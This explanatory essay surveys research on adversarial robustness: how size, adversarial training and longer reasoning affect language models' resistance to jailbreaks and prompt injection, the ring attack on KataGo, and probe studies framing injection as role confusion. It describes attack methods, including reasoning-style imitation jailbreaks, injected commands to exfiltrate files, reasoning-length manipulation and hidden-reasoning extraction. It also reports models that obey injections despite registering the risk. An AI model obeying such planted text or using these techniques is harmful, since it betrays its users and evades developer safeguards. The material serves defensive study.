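Without training against attacks, larger language models resist adversarial text better than smaller ones on some tasks but not on others. Longer reasoning often helps, especially when the model has a clear rule to apply, but it adds little when the rule is vague or the attacker has tuned the attack to reasoning models.

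### Why text loses less than images

A language model receives text almost intact. It looks up each token (a word or piece of a word) in a table that gives each token a distinct code, so different token sequences always produce different inputs. In the notation used earlier for images, I(A; Z) = I(A; X), which means the encoding removes no information about the right answer.

A reasoning model can also go back to the exact words of a text, because each new token it writes can draw on every earlier position. It can copy a suspicious passage into its reasoning and process it again with the question and its earlier reasoning available. It can't copy a picture this way. It can only describe the picture in words, and a corrupted image code will usually produce a wrong description.

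Many text attacks also add to the original text without changing it. A spam email with ten meaningless tokens at the end is still spam, and a model that labels it legitimate still has the whole email in its input. Either the model did not use the evidence or something overrode it, so a better reasoner could in principle get the answer right.

### Size without safety training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested whether larger models do get it right. They used the Pythia family, from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters, and the stronger Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 to 14 billion. They trained the models on up to six classification tasks:

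- Spam: is an email spam?
- IMDB: is a film review positive?
- Helpful: which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful?
- Harmless: which of two chatbot conversations is less harmful?
- PasswordMatch: do two passwords match?
- WordLength: which of two words is longer?

A seventh task tested whether Qwen2.5 models that already had safety training would refuse harmful requests. The main attack used the model's internals to choose ten tokens to add to the end of the text. The attack success rate counted only examples that a model had got right before the attack, so a weak model's ordinary mistakes did not count as successful attacks.

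On IMDB, the attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On Spam, increasing model size from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters made the attack more successful. On WordLength, size made no clear difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models did better on IMDB and Harmless but not on Spam. Models improved steadily with size only on the refusal task, and Howe and colleagues attribute this to the safety training.

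Chance may explain some of the unevenness. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the project, found that the random seed or the exact point where pretraining stopped could affect robustness more than doubling a model's size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase. Training may arrive at any of several solutions that work equally well on ordinary text, only some of which resist attack.

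The figure of less than 20% also depends on how hard the attacker tried. The IMDB attack ran for only ten steps, and success rose smoothly with more computation in all the models. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, show how a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is. They trained a search model to resist small edits such as swapped characters. An attack that looked for harmful edits in a limited way then succeeded 9% of the time, but a more thorough one succeeded 78% of the time.

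### Reward models

Tamber and colleagues also tested reward models, which score a language model's answers to guide its training. The language model can learn to exploit mistakes in those scores. The researchers tested three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which as far as they knew had no adversarial training. They edited answers that people had rejected until each scored higher than the preferred answer or the edits reached a step limit. In a separate test, they added an unrelated sentence to a good answer and checked whether its score went up.

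| Parameters | Simple edits to characters and words | Swaps guided by the model's internals | Swaps that suit the surrounding text | Unrelated sentence raised the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 86.0% | 86.3% | 95.0% | 0.46% |
| 3 billion | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% | 0.56% |
| 8 billion | 84.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% | 2.01% |

The middle model was the hardest to fool with edits, while the largest was about as easy to fool as the smallest. This is good evidence that a larger reward model isn't necessarily safer. It doesn't show that size has no effect, because the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, started from Llama 3.1 and the other two from Llama 3.2. Of the two Llama 3.2 models, the larger did better against all three kinds of edit.

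### Larger chatbots

Studies of chatbots often compare models that differ in much more than size. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model break its safety rules. The jailbreaks succeeded 30.8% of the time against a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 18.4% against a Llama model with 8 billion, and 62.0% against a Mistral model with 7 billion. The developer's training seems to matter more here than a difference of a few billion parameters.

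*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) covered a much wider range, from 12 billion to a trillion parameters, and found no significant correlation between size and attack success across nine models. But the attack, which ran over several turns of conversation, succeeded at least 97% of the time against both the smallest model and the largest, which is too often to reveal small differences in robustness.

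One way around this problem is to measure how much computation an attack takes. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) did this for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. An attack that searched for harmful tokens needed 20 times as much computation against the largest model as against the smallest. Since the largest model takes about 14 times as much computation to run, most of that increase probably comes from the extra computation in each attempt. For another type of jailbreak, the computation needed rose only 2.8-fold, and the success rate fell only from 99% to 94%.

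### When both sides spend more

Adversarial training made the models much less vulnerable to attack. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 more examples and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary text. Five rounds reduced attack success on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds reduced it to below 5% at every model size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation overall, because each round required more.

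This is correction by retraining, and it did not protect the models against every attack. They had been trained on strings at the end of a text. Larger models also resisted strings inserted 90% of the way through, which suggests they had learned something more general than ignoring the last few tokens. But no model reliably resisted strings at the beginning.

An attacker can spend more too, so Howe and colleagues compared the two budgets. Let D be the computation spent on adversarial training and A the computation an attacker then needs to succeed 2% of the time. For a model of a given size, the relationship was roughly

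A = c × D^s,

where c depends on the model and s is the slope of the line when both axes are logarithmic. The slope was below 1 at every size.

Suppose s = 0.5. If the defender doubles D, the attacker needs 2^0.5, or about 1.41, times as much computation to keep succeeding 2% of the time. An attacker who also doubles their computation will therefore succeed more often than that. To cancel out each doubling by the attacker, the defender would have to quadruple D. With a slope of 1, equal doublings would cancel out.

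Larger models might still favour the defender in the long run, because c grows with size. Each step of an attack and each round of training takes about ten times as much compute on a model ten times larger, which alone would give neither side an advantage. But the larger model also needs fewer rounds of training to become equally robust, so the defender's compute increases less than the attacker's.

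*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) supports this argument with a similar set-up. It measured how much computation adversarial training took, including the search for attacks to train on, to hold the success rate of a fixed-length attack to 10% or less. That computation grew with model size raised to a power of about 0.55 to 0.66. A model ten times larger would therefore need about 3.5 to 4.6 times as much computation to defend, while running the same attack against it would take about ten times as much. If the trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more computation than defending it.

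That forecast depends on the defender training against the right attack. In the same study, training on random strings did not bring the stronger attack's success rate down to 10% at any model size. Howe and colleagues likewise found that the slope was worse for the defender when the attacker put the string in a new place. An attacker might also avoid the computation a large model requires by developing the attack on a small one and reusing it. Researchers fooled commercial image models this way, with changes calculated on public encoders.

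### Longer reasoning

Researchers can increase a model's reasoning without retraining it, so they can directly test whether more reasoning corrects vulnerabilities during use. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how much computation OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini used for each answer. They did not train the models against the attacks or warn them that attacks were coming.

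In the simplest test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore everything inside a marked block. The attacker could write anything in the block, and the goal was to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the right answer, or multiply the right answer by 7. Longer attacks worked better, but at any given length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. When the goal was to multiply by 7, the success rate first rose with a little more reasoning, probably because the model needed some computation for the extra multiplication.

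Reasoning also helped when a web page contained both the answer to a question and planted instructions to output a certain word. In most settings, the attack stopped working once the model had reasoned long enough. The models also got better at following unambiguous rules and resisting a collection of known jailbreaks.

Longer reasoning did not help when an automated attacker could freely reword a harmful request. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning, often by removing the harmful intent and asking for information with both good and bad uses. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the grader and the model's rules, since the rules might allow an answer that the grader marked as a violation. If they are right, the model had read the request correctly, and longer reasoning could not have settled a question that the rules left open.

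The attack most like an altered image used "soft tokens", lists of numbers fed directly to the model in place of words. The researchers calculated these numbers from the model's internals, which an ordinary user cannot do. More reasoning still helped on nearly all the arithmetic tasks, even though the model had no exact words to reread. But with enough soft tokens, the attack remained quite effective at every level of reasoning tested, even when the researchers limited the tokens' size.

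Forty people who didn't know how much o1-preview was reasoning also tried to make it break its safety rules. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels, 15.6 to 16.8 at the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. When the researchers reused successful prompts at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

An attacker can also target the reasoning itself. One prompt made o1-mini reason less, which left it more vulnerable, although a monitor could flag an unusually short chain of reasoning. At all but the lowest reasoning level, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases. The model may have become stuck in unproductive loops, or the hardest attacks may have caused both the long reasoning and the failures.

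Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for a model to respond safely: it can separate the parts of its input, such as instructions and data; there are rules about what to do; it knows those rules; and it applies them correctly to the case at hand. Their results show that reasoning helps models apply the rules, but they do not address the other three conditions. This fits the prediction by McDonald and colleagues that reasoning adds more robustness to models that are already robust.

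### When the attacker can read the reasoning

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They varied the length of reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens by cutting it off or prompting the model to continue.

When only the final answer counted, their results mostly agreed with OpenAI's. With the longest reasoning, QwQ-32B ignored planted instructions about 75% of the time, up from about 35% with the shortest, and kept a secret from its prompt about 80% of the time, up from about 60%. Longer reasoning made little difference to whether models refused harmful requests. In the test with planted instructions, the prompts told the models not to follow other instructions in the data, so the models had a clear rule to apply.

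Wu and colleagues then counted a failure whenever forbidden material appeared in the reasoning itself, and the trend reversed. In the injection test, one 14-billion-parameter model went from about 90% robust with 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20% with 16,000. They explain this with a simple calculation. If each token carries at least a probability p of revealing something forbidden, the probability that this happens somewhere in L tokens is at least

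1 − (1 − p)^L.

If the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance (p) of revealing something at each token, the chance that it does so at least once is about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. Longer reasoning can only raise this risk, because the model cannot take back what it has already written. The risk would rise more slowly if p fell during the reasoning, and p may fall sharply once the model has recognised an attack.

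Whether the reversal matters depends on what the attacker wants. If the attacker can read the reasoning, a secret password or harmful instructions in it are a real leak. But someone who plants an instruction in a web page usually wants to control the final answer or action, and a model might repeat the instruction in its reasoning and still not follow it. Wu and colleagues say the reversal is less of a practical concern for prompt injection.

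Hiding the reasoning does not solve the problem if the model can act while it reasons. Researchers told open models that they could call outside software while reasoning, and counted unsafe calls. One model's robustness fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens. The calls were simulated, so this is weaker evidence about commercial models with real tools. Hidden reasoning can also leak. In a public competition, people extracted it from both o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

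### Do newer models benefit?

Tests from 2026 give mixed results. *Safety Paradox* (2026) tested one jailbreak on several models at different levels of reasoning effort. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write prompt injections specifically for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra. The table gives attack success rates, which are comparable only within a row.

| | No reasoning | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
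|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, jailbreak | 98.7% | 91.2% | 6.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5, jailbreak | 99.0% | 33.7% | about 51.5% | about 51.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra, prompt injection | – | 19.4% | 18.3% | 17.6% |

The gpt-oss-20b results are the clearest recent replication of the OpenAI study, since the attack went from almost always working to almost never working. GPT-5 also gained a lot from some reasoning, but lost part of that gain when it reasoned more. Extra effort made very little difference to GPT-5.6-Terra. One likely reason is that Yin and colleagues trained their attacker against this model at medium reasoning effort, so the attacker had learned to write injections that survive reasoning. But there is no result for Terra without reasoning, so it may already have gained most of the benefit at low effort, as GPT-5 did.

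Reasoning seems to help most when the model has to work something out. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) spread a harmful aim across separate pieces of text, so a model could recognise it only by combining them. The safety score of gpt-oss-120b rose from 72% at low reasoning effort to 91% at medium, then barely changed at high. By contrast, *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) asked models to judge whether a prompt was an attack, and every model did better without thinking, some slightly and others clearly. Those models had short thinking budgets, so longer reasoning might have changed the result.

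Developers' defences can matter more than size or reasoning. According to VentureBeat, planted instructions hijacked Claude Opus 4.8's browser agent in 31.5% of attempts with thinking on and no safeguards. With safeguards, that fell to 0.5% with thinking on and zero with it off. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports attack success rates within 15 attempts of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in its family. Sol resisted attacks better than its less capable relatives Terra (30.4%) and Luna (43.9%), but hardly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.5 (20.8%).

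## Why did superhuman Go programs lose to a simple strategy?

The best Go programs lost to a simple strategy because their neural networks badly misjudged a rare kind of position, and their search for better moves relied on those same networks. Search plays roughly the same role in a Go program as written reasoning does in a language model. Researchers can increase the amount of search a thousandfold and count how often the program still fails.

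In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of stones by filling all of its liberties, the empty points next to it.

### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo is a leading open-source Go program. Its creator, Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes a neural network with two main outputs. The policy gives each possible move a probability of being good, and the value estimates who will win. A search then explores moves and replies, starting from the current position. At each step it follows the move c with the highest

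V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + n(c)),

where P(c) is the policy's probability for the move, n(c) is how often the search has tried it, and N is the number of tries for all moves at that point. V(c) is the average value estimate over every position the search has examined after c. The second term sends the search towards promising moves that it has rarely tried. Each trip through the tree is called a visit and usually adds one new position.

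Averaging many estimates shrinks independent errors but not errors that all the estimates share. If the network's errors were independent, with a typical size of 20 percentage points, averaging 10,000 estimates would shrink the typical error to 20/√10,000, or 0.2 points. But if the network overrates every position containing a certain doomed group by 90 points, the average will be 90 points too high no matter how many estimates it includes.

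The search can escape such an error only by reaching positions that the network judges correctly, such as those after the opponent has captured the group. Suppose the network gives KataGo a 99% chance of winning before the capture and 1% after it. If a share s of the examined positions come after the capture, then

V = 0.99(1 − s) + 0.01s = 0.99 − 0.98s.

A safe move rated at 97% looks better once s exceeds about 2%. A few positions that reveal the capture are therefore enough to change the program's choice, but the search has to reach them. With five plausible moves at each turn, there are about 16,000 sequences of six moves and 390,000 of eight. In practice, the search concentrates on moves to which the policy assigns high probability, so the capture is easier to find if its moves are among them and harder if they are not.

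### The attack

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program on about a million games against fixed versions of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. An earlier attacker had learned to make KataGo end the game too soon, which worked only when KataGo searched little or not at all. The team added a rule to block this and trained again, and the new attacker found a strategy that also worked when KataGo searched more.

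| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman above 128 visits. The attacker, using only 600 visits, won most games even when KataGo used ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

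The attacker was bad at Go. A novice on the team beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and it had a beginner's rank after more than 2,300 public games on a Go server. It therefore beat KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness rather than by playing better.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the strategy from the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo-based program on the server, and won again after giving it nine extra stones at the start. According to Wang and colleagues, a professional with that advantage would beat any opponent almost every time. The strategy is simple only for a strong player. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a blog post explaining the attack, compares Pelrine's level to that of an international master in chess.

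### Groups that form a ring

The attacker places a small group where KataGo is strong and lets KataGo surround it. The attacker then gradually surrounds the ring formed by KataGo's stones. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the attacker captures the ring. A human player could easily save the ring, for example by capturing the small group inside it.

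Wu proposed an explanation in the comments on the blog post. KataGo's network is convolutional, so information mostly passes between neighbouring points, one step per layer. To count a group's liberties, the network could add up those on one side of each stone and pass the total to the other side. This works for a group shaped like a line or a branching tree. In a ring, the count can travel round and include the same liberties again, so that four liberties register as eight or twelve and the group seems safe. Wu guessed that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000, so training would rarely reward a better method.

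Wang and colleagues found that the ring itself affects the network's evaluation. When they broke a ring by changing the colour of one stone, the evaluation changed dramatically, even though the best move and the safety of every group stayed the same. The clearest differences between the network's processing of the two positions were in a few channels at layer 26, well past the network's halfway point. Later training on ring positions changed the same channels. The error therefore seems to develop as the network processes the board, since the description it receives is exact. Nobody has shown whether those channels hold an inflated count of liberties.

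### When deeper search finds the danger

An expert on the team picked ten positions in which KataGo had its last chance to win but chose a losing move. The team then let KataGo search longer to find out how much search it needed to avoid the losing move.

| Visits | Positions where KataGo ranked a right move first |
|---|---|
| 1,600 (as in the original games) | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
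| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

This is good evidence that more reasoning can overcome the network's error during play. But these positions came from an early attacker, which had trained against KataGo using at most 256 visits. The final attacker had trained against up to 131,072 visits and set deeper traps. In games it won against KataGo with 10 million visits, KataGo's last chance to avoid the capture came an average of 8.4 moves beforehand, compared with 6.4 for the early attacker. With five plausible moves per turn, two extra moves mean 25 times as many sequences to examine. When the team gave KataGo 1 billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with 1 million, it still chose a losing move in all five.

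More search therefore helps a Go program avoid a given trap, but an attacker that trains against a program that searches more can learn to set deeper traps. For a similar reason, the prompt injections that researchers trained against GPT-5.6-Terra may have kept working when the model reasoned longer.

The fall in the attacker's win rate from 97% to 72% may also overstate how well search corrects the error. The attacker predicted KataGo's replies as if KataGo did not search, so its predictions probably got worse as KataGo searched more. KataGo may also have formed fewer rings without judging them any better.

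### Three defences

Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's training in December 2022. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. Like the language models that had adversarial training, KataGo learned to resist one attack but was still vulnerable to a new version of it.

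In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two further defences. The table gives the win rates of new ring attacks against each.

| Defence | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | 65% | 27% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 network | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 59% | 42% |
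| Vision transformer in place of the convolutional network | Not reported | 78% |

The May 2024 network had trained on positions from the attack that beat its predecessor, but it lost to a new ring attack. The December 2023 network could also be tricked into giving away two stones for no benefit. One attacker won 91% of games against it this way at 512 visits, but the attack did not hold up as well against more search.

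For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues repeatedly trained an attacker against KataGo and then trained KataGo against that attacker. The final version of KataGo usually beat the attackers it had trained against, but the next attacker won most games against it at 4,096 visits. All the attackers exploited rings, which differed in size and shape in ways that hardly matter to a human defender. The defence also seems to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play, since the original network won 66% of games against the defended one.

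This defence did make search more useful against one attack. A newly trained attacker won 81% of games when the defended network used 512 visits, but only 4% when it used 4,096. McDonald and colleagues similarly found that longer reasoning helped in one of their image tests only after they had made the encoder more robust. But the benefit in Go was also uneven, because the strongest attacker still won 42% of games when the network used 65,536 visits.

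The third defence tested Wu's explanation. In a vision transformer, distant parts of the board can exchange information directly, so the network does not have to pass counts from neighbour to neighbour. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch that reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits. The original attacker, which had never trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. So the weakness doesn't require a convolutional design, although a much deeper transformer might still avoid it.

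The rarity of large rings remains a plausible cause, and self-play may make the problem worse. KataGo trains its network to match what the search finds, so mistakes that the search exposes tend to disappear. But in self-play both sides use the same network. If one side overrates its ring, the other probably does too and doesn't attack it, so the mistake goes unexploited.

But self-play is unlikely to be the whole cause. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers and learned only from human games. Over 720 games, the ring attack worked less often against this network than against a purely convolutional one, but it still sometimes succeeded. Large rings are rare in human games, as they are in self-play.

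### Go programs in 2026

KataGo remains extremely strong in ordinary play. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one in July. But Shin had a two-stone advantage and five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move, according to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026). Pelrine, a much weaker player, had beaten a KataGo program while giving it nine stones.

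A month later, the champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can beat the strongest programs by deliberately playing like a fool, even after giving them nine stones. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports the remark but no test, and Ke may have been describing the earlier attacks. The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their results do not show whether current versions are still vulnerable.

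### Great skill and a gross error

KataGo's network differs from an encapsulated perceptual module in that it receives the exact position, its estimates reflect nearly everything the program has learned about Go, and the search can override them. But the search can't change the network's estimate of a given position during a game. It can only outweigh that estimate with estimates of later positions. This works for shallow traps but failed for the deepest ones, even with a billion visits. Whether the vulnerability counts as encapsulated therefore depends on how much search is available.

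KataGo's losses are strong evidence that skill on ordinary inputs does not guarantee robustness. KataGo would be expected to be more robust than an image classifier, because it trained by playing against an opponent that was also trained to win, whereas image classifiers usually learn from photographs that nobody has altered to fool them.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that people should expect such combinations. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and argue that it has too many dimensions to measure on a single scale. AI systems work so differently from people that they may combine superhuman insight with errors few people would make, even within one domain. On this view, a glaring mistake does not by itself show that a system lacks intelligence, just as optical illusions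 do not show that people lack it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel do not discuss the attacks on KataGo, but KataGo fits their description well.

The comparison with people is not quite fair, because nobody has attacked a human player in the same way. A commenter on *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy* suggests that playing the same professional millions of times, reset to the same moment each time, might also reveal a repeatable blind spot. Still, a professional who lost a ring of stones this way would probably watch for rings in the next game, while KataGo stays the same until somebody retrains it.

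That difference supports an objection to drawing wider lessons from Go. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls the intelligence of systems that excel at chess and Go "calculator-like". KataGo cannot reason about why its opponent is playing strangely, or switch to another method of counting liberties. A system with general reasoning might do both, so KataGo's failures don't show whether general reasoning would remove this kind of error.

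The objection is right about that, but the case is still evidence that more reasoning of the same kind won't be enough. KataGo's search applied the rules perfectly and could examine a billion positions, but it failed because it relied on the faulty network to judge them. A language model's written reasoning likewise comes from the network whose mistakes it is supposed to catch. General reasoning would help most if it led the system to a check that does not share the fault. In Go, a few lines of ordinary code can count a ring's liberties exactly, and current AI agents could easily write that code. But an agent would also need a reason to run the check while it still estimated a 99% chance of winning.

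## Is prompt injection an error of perception or of judgement?

Prompt injection seems to involve both kinds of error. Models often represent injected text as if it came from a more trusted source, which is an error of perception. They also follow some injections even though their internal activity, and sometimes their written reasoning, contains signs of the risk, which is an error of judgement. The difference matters because more reasoning may not help a model that has mistaken the source of the text, while a model that already has the right information may only need to use it.

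### One stream of text

A language model receives everything as a single sequence of tokens, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the web pages and emails that tools fetch, and the model's own earlier reasoning. Tags mark where each part begins and ends and give it a role: system, user, tool or the model itself. Developers train models to give these roles different authority. System text outranks user text, and tool text should provide information but not commands. The model is supposed to act on the conclusions of its own earlier reasoning.

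In a typical injection, a command arrives in the tool role and the model obeys it. One hypothesis is that the model misperceives the command as the user's. The other is that it correctly represents the command as tool output but judges badly and obeys it. Perceiving text as coming from a source means here only that the model's internal activity represents the text as coming from that source.

The role tags stay in the input under both hypotheses, so the model still has evidence of each passage's role. If it misperceives a role, something else about the text must be overriding the tag.

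### Measuring the role a model perceives

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained probes to measure this. Real conversations would make poor training data, because user text has user tags and also sounds like a user, so a probe could learn either. The researchers instead took passages of ordinary text and wrapped each one in five different tags. Since the words were identical, a probe could tell the roles apart only by how the tags changed the model's activity. For the activity h at a given token, the probe estimates

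P(role | h),

and averaging this over a passage gives the passage's score for that role.

They then applied the probes to a short conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, about growing tomatoes. The probes scored the model's reasoning as 85% reasoning with the correct tags and 83% with no tags. When the researchers put the whole conversation under a user tag, the same text still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. The researchers had trained the probes only on tags, but the probes responded to the style of the text, which an attacker can imitate.

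That was one conversation, but a larger test gave similar results. Ye and colleagues took 200 conversations and moved user-written text under a tool tag, as happens when a web page contains a command that sounds like it came from a user.

| | User tag: user score | User tag: tool score | Tool tag: user score | Tool tag: tool score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 0.0% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
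| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 3.8% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 5.3% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 4.1% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tag had some effect. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average user score was about 20 times the tool score under the right tag and only about 4 times under the wrong one. Style had a larger effect, so the wrong role still scored higher.

Ye and colleagues call this role confusion and conclude that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space" (the model's internal representation). This claim is stronger than their results support. They show that style and tags affect the same measured signal and that style usually has the larger effect. But the model could recover the true role from a small but consistent effect of the tag, and the tag might be easier to read elsewhere in the model's activity. A probe trained on text whose style and tag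 conflict would test this.

Role confusion also occurs without an attack. Ye and colleagues found that the later a token came in the input, the less it registered as system text, and that inserting more system tags made no difference. This could explain why instructions in long system prompts tend to lose their priority.

### Does misperception cause obedience?

The researchers' main attack imitates the style of a model's reasoning. On a set of 313 harmful requests, six OpenAI models complied at most 4% of the time with the plain requests or standard jailbreaks. With the imitation, the three GPT-5 models complied 17–52% of the time and the other three more than 80%. Rewording the same argument in ordinary prose cut the average success rate from 61% to 10%. Absurd arguments worked almost as well as plausible ones, succeeding 60% of the time compared with 63%.

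This is the best behavioural evidence for misperception. A model that treated the text as a stranger's argument should have responded more to whether the argument made sense and less to how it sounded. The probe scores on gpt-oss-20b fit this explanation. The imitation scored 79% as reasoning, higher than the model's real reasoning at 68%, while the reworded version scored 29%. Across 626 attempts, the success rate rose from 9% for the lowest-scoring attempts to 90% for the highest-scoring.

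Ye and colleagues also tested ordinary injections, again on gpt-oss-20b. An agent had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a private file. The researchers placed the same command in 212 different framings, some of which included a claim about who wrote it. Over 1,000 trials, the attack's success rate rose from 2% when the command registered least strongly as user text to 70% when it registered most strongly. The strength of this registration predicted success even after the researchers accounted for the role claimed in the framing.

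These are still correlations. A framing might make a command more persuasive and also raise its user score, without the higher score causing the model to obey. To test whether the score has this effect, researchers have to change the model's activity while keeping the text the same.

In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) first compared how Qwen-2.5-7B represents requests to carry out a command and requests to summarise a note containing the same command. A probe ranked a command to carry out above one to summarise about 92% of the time, even when the researchers reversed the link between quotation marks and role that the probe had been trained on. The model therefore did represent whether it was supposed to act on the command.

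They then swapped only the component along the direction in the model's activity that separated these two cases between pairs of prompts. In later layers, this changed which tool the model chose 82–98% of the time, while swapping everything else did so 4–7% of the time. In earlier layers, where a probe could already read the role, the swap never changed the choice.

This shows that the direction affects actions, but it may represent more than role. Both prompts in each pair were genuine user requests, one about the weather and one for a calculation, so they did not differ in authority, and the direction must also carry information about which tool the request needs. Edits along the direction reduced obedience to injected commands from 46% to 26% in one controlled test and from 88% to 12% in another. Misperception is therefore probably one cause of prompt injection, though these edits may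 also have affected other parts of the decision.

### Registering the attack and obeying anyway

One example suggests that misperception isn't the whole explanation. In pnote.eu's *Prompt injection is not about segmentation*, a model that was supposed to check a message's grammar instead told a joke, because the message asked for one. When asked separately to split the same input into instruction and data, the model did so correctly. This suggests that the model could make the distinction when asked but did not apply it when acting. The example gives less support to the post's stronger conclusion that the separation doesn't exist inside the model.

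*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same gap on a larger scale. The researchers tested eight open models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks such as email and banking. Before a model began its reply, a probe used its hidden states to estimate whether the latest tool result contained an injection. On new attacks, tasks and system prompts, the probe scored a turn with an injection higher than a turn without one 93–98% of the time. For two models, the researchers also rewrote injections until they succeeded, and the probes still ranked these turns correctly more than 99% of the time. The models were obeying injections even though their hidden states clearly differed from those for ordinary text.

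The probe's success does not mean the models represented the text as an attack. Injections often address the assistant directly and give it orders, so the probe could be detecting orders in an unusual place. The models' written reasoning is more direct evidence of bad judgement. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) describes Dong and colleagues' analysis of 634 turns in which the probe had flagged a real injection to Qwen3-8B. In 47.0% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action. In another 30.9%, its reasoning did not explicitly discuss the risk.

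Dong and colleagues then tried to make the models use what they had registered. In one version, they put a warning about injections in the system prompt. In another, they began the model's reasoning with a short reminder at every turn, whether or not there was an attack.

| | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no change | 7.7% | 43.2% | 34.6% | 47.2% | 44.0% |
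| Attack success, warning in system prompt | 8.0% | 31.2% | 3.4% | 38.8% | 26.3% |
| Attack success, reminder in reasoning | 2.3% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 3.6% | 7.0% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, no change | 50.7% | 93.8% | 92.4% | 65.6% | 70.6% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, reminder in reasoning | 29.2% | 82.6% | 82.4% | 54.3% | 56.0% |

The reminder did not reveal whether a particular page contained an injection, so the models must have worked that out once their reasoning addressed the question. This is correction in use, so most of these failures were not encapsulated vulnerabilities. However, the attacks were not designed to get past the reminder, and the reminder made every model in the table worse at ordinary tasks. Adding it only when the probe detected an injection avoided most of that loss.

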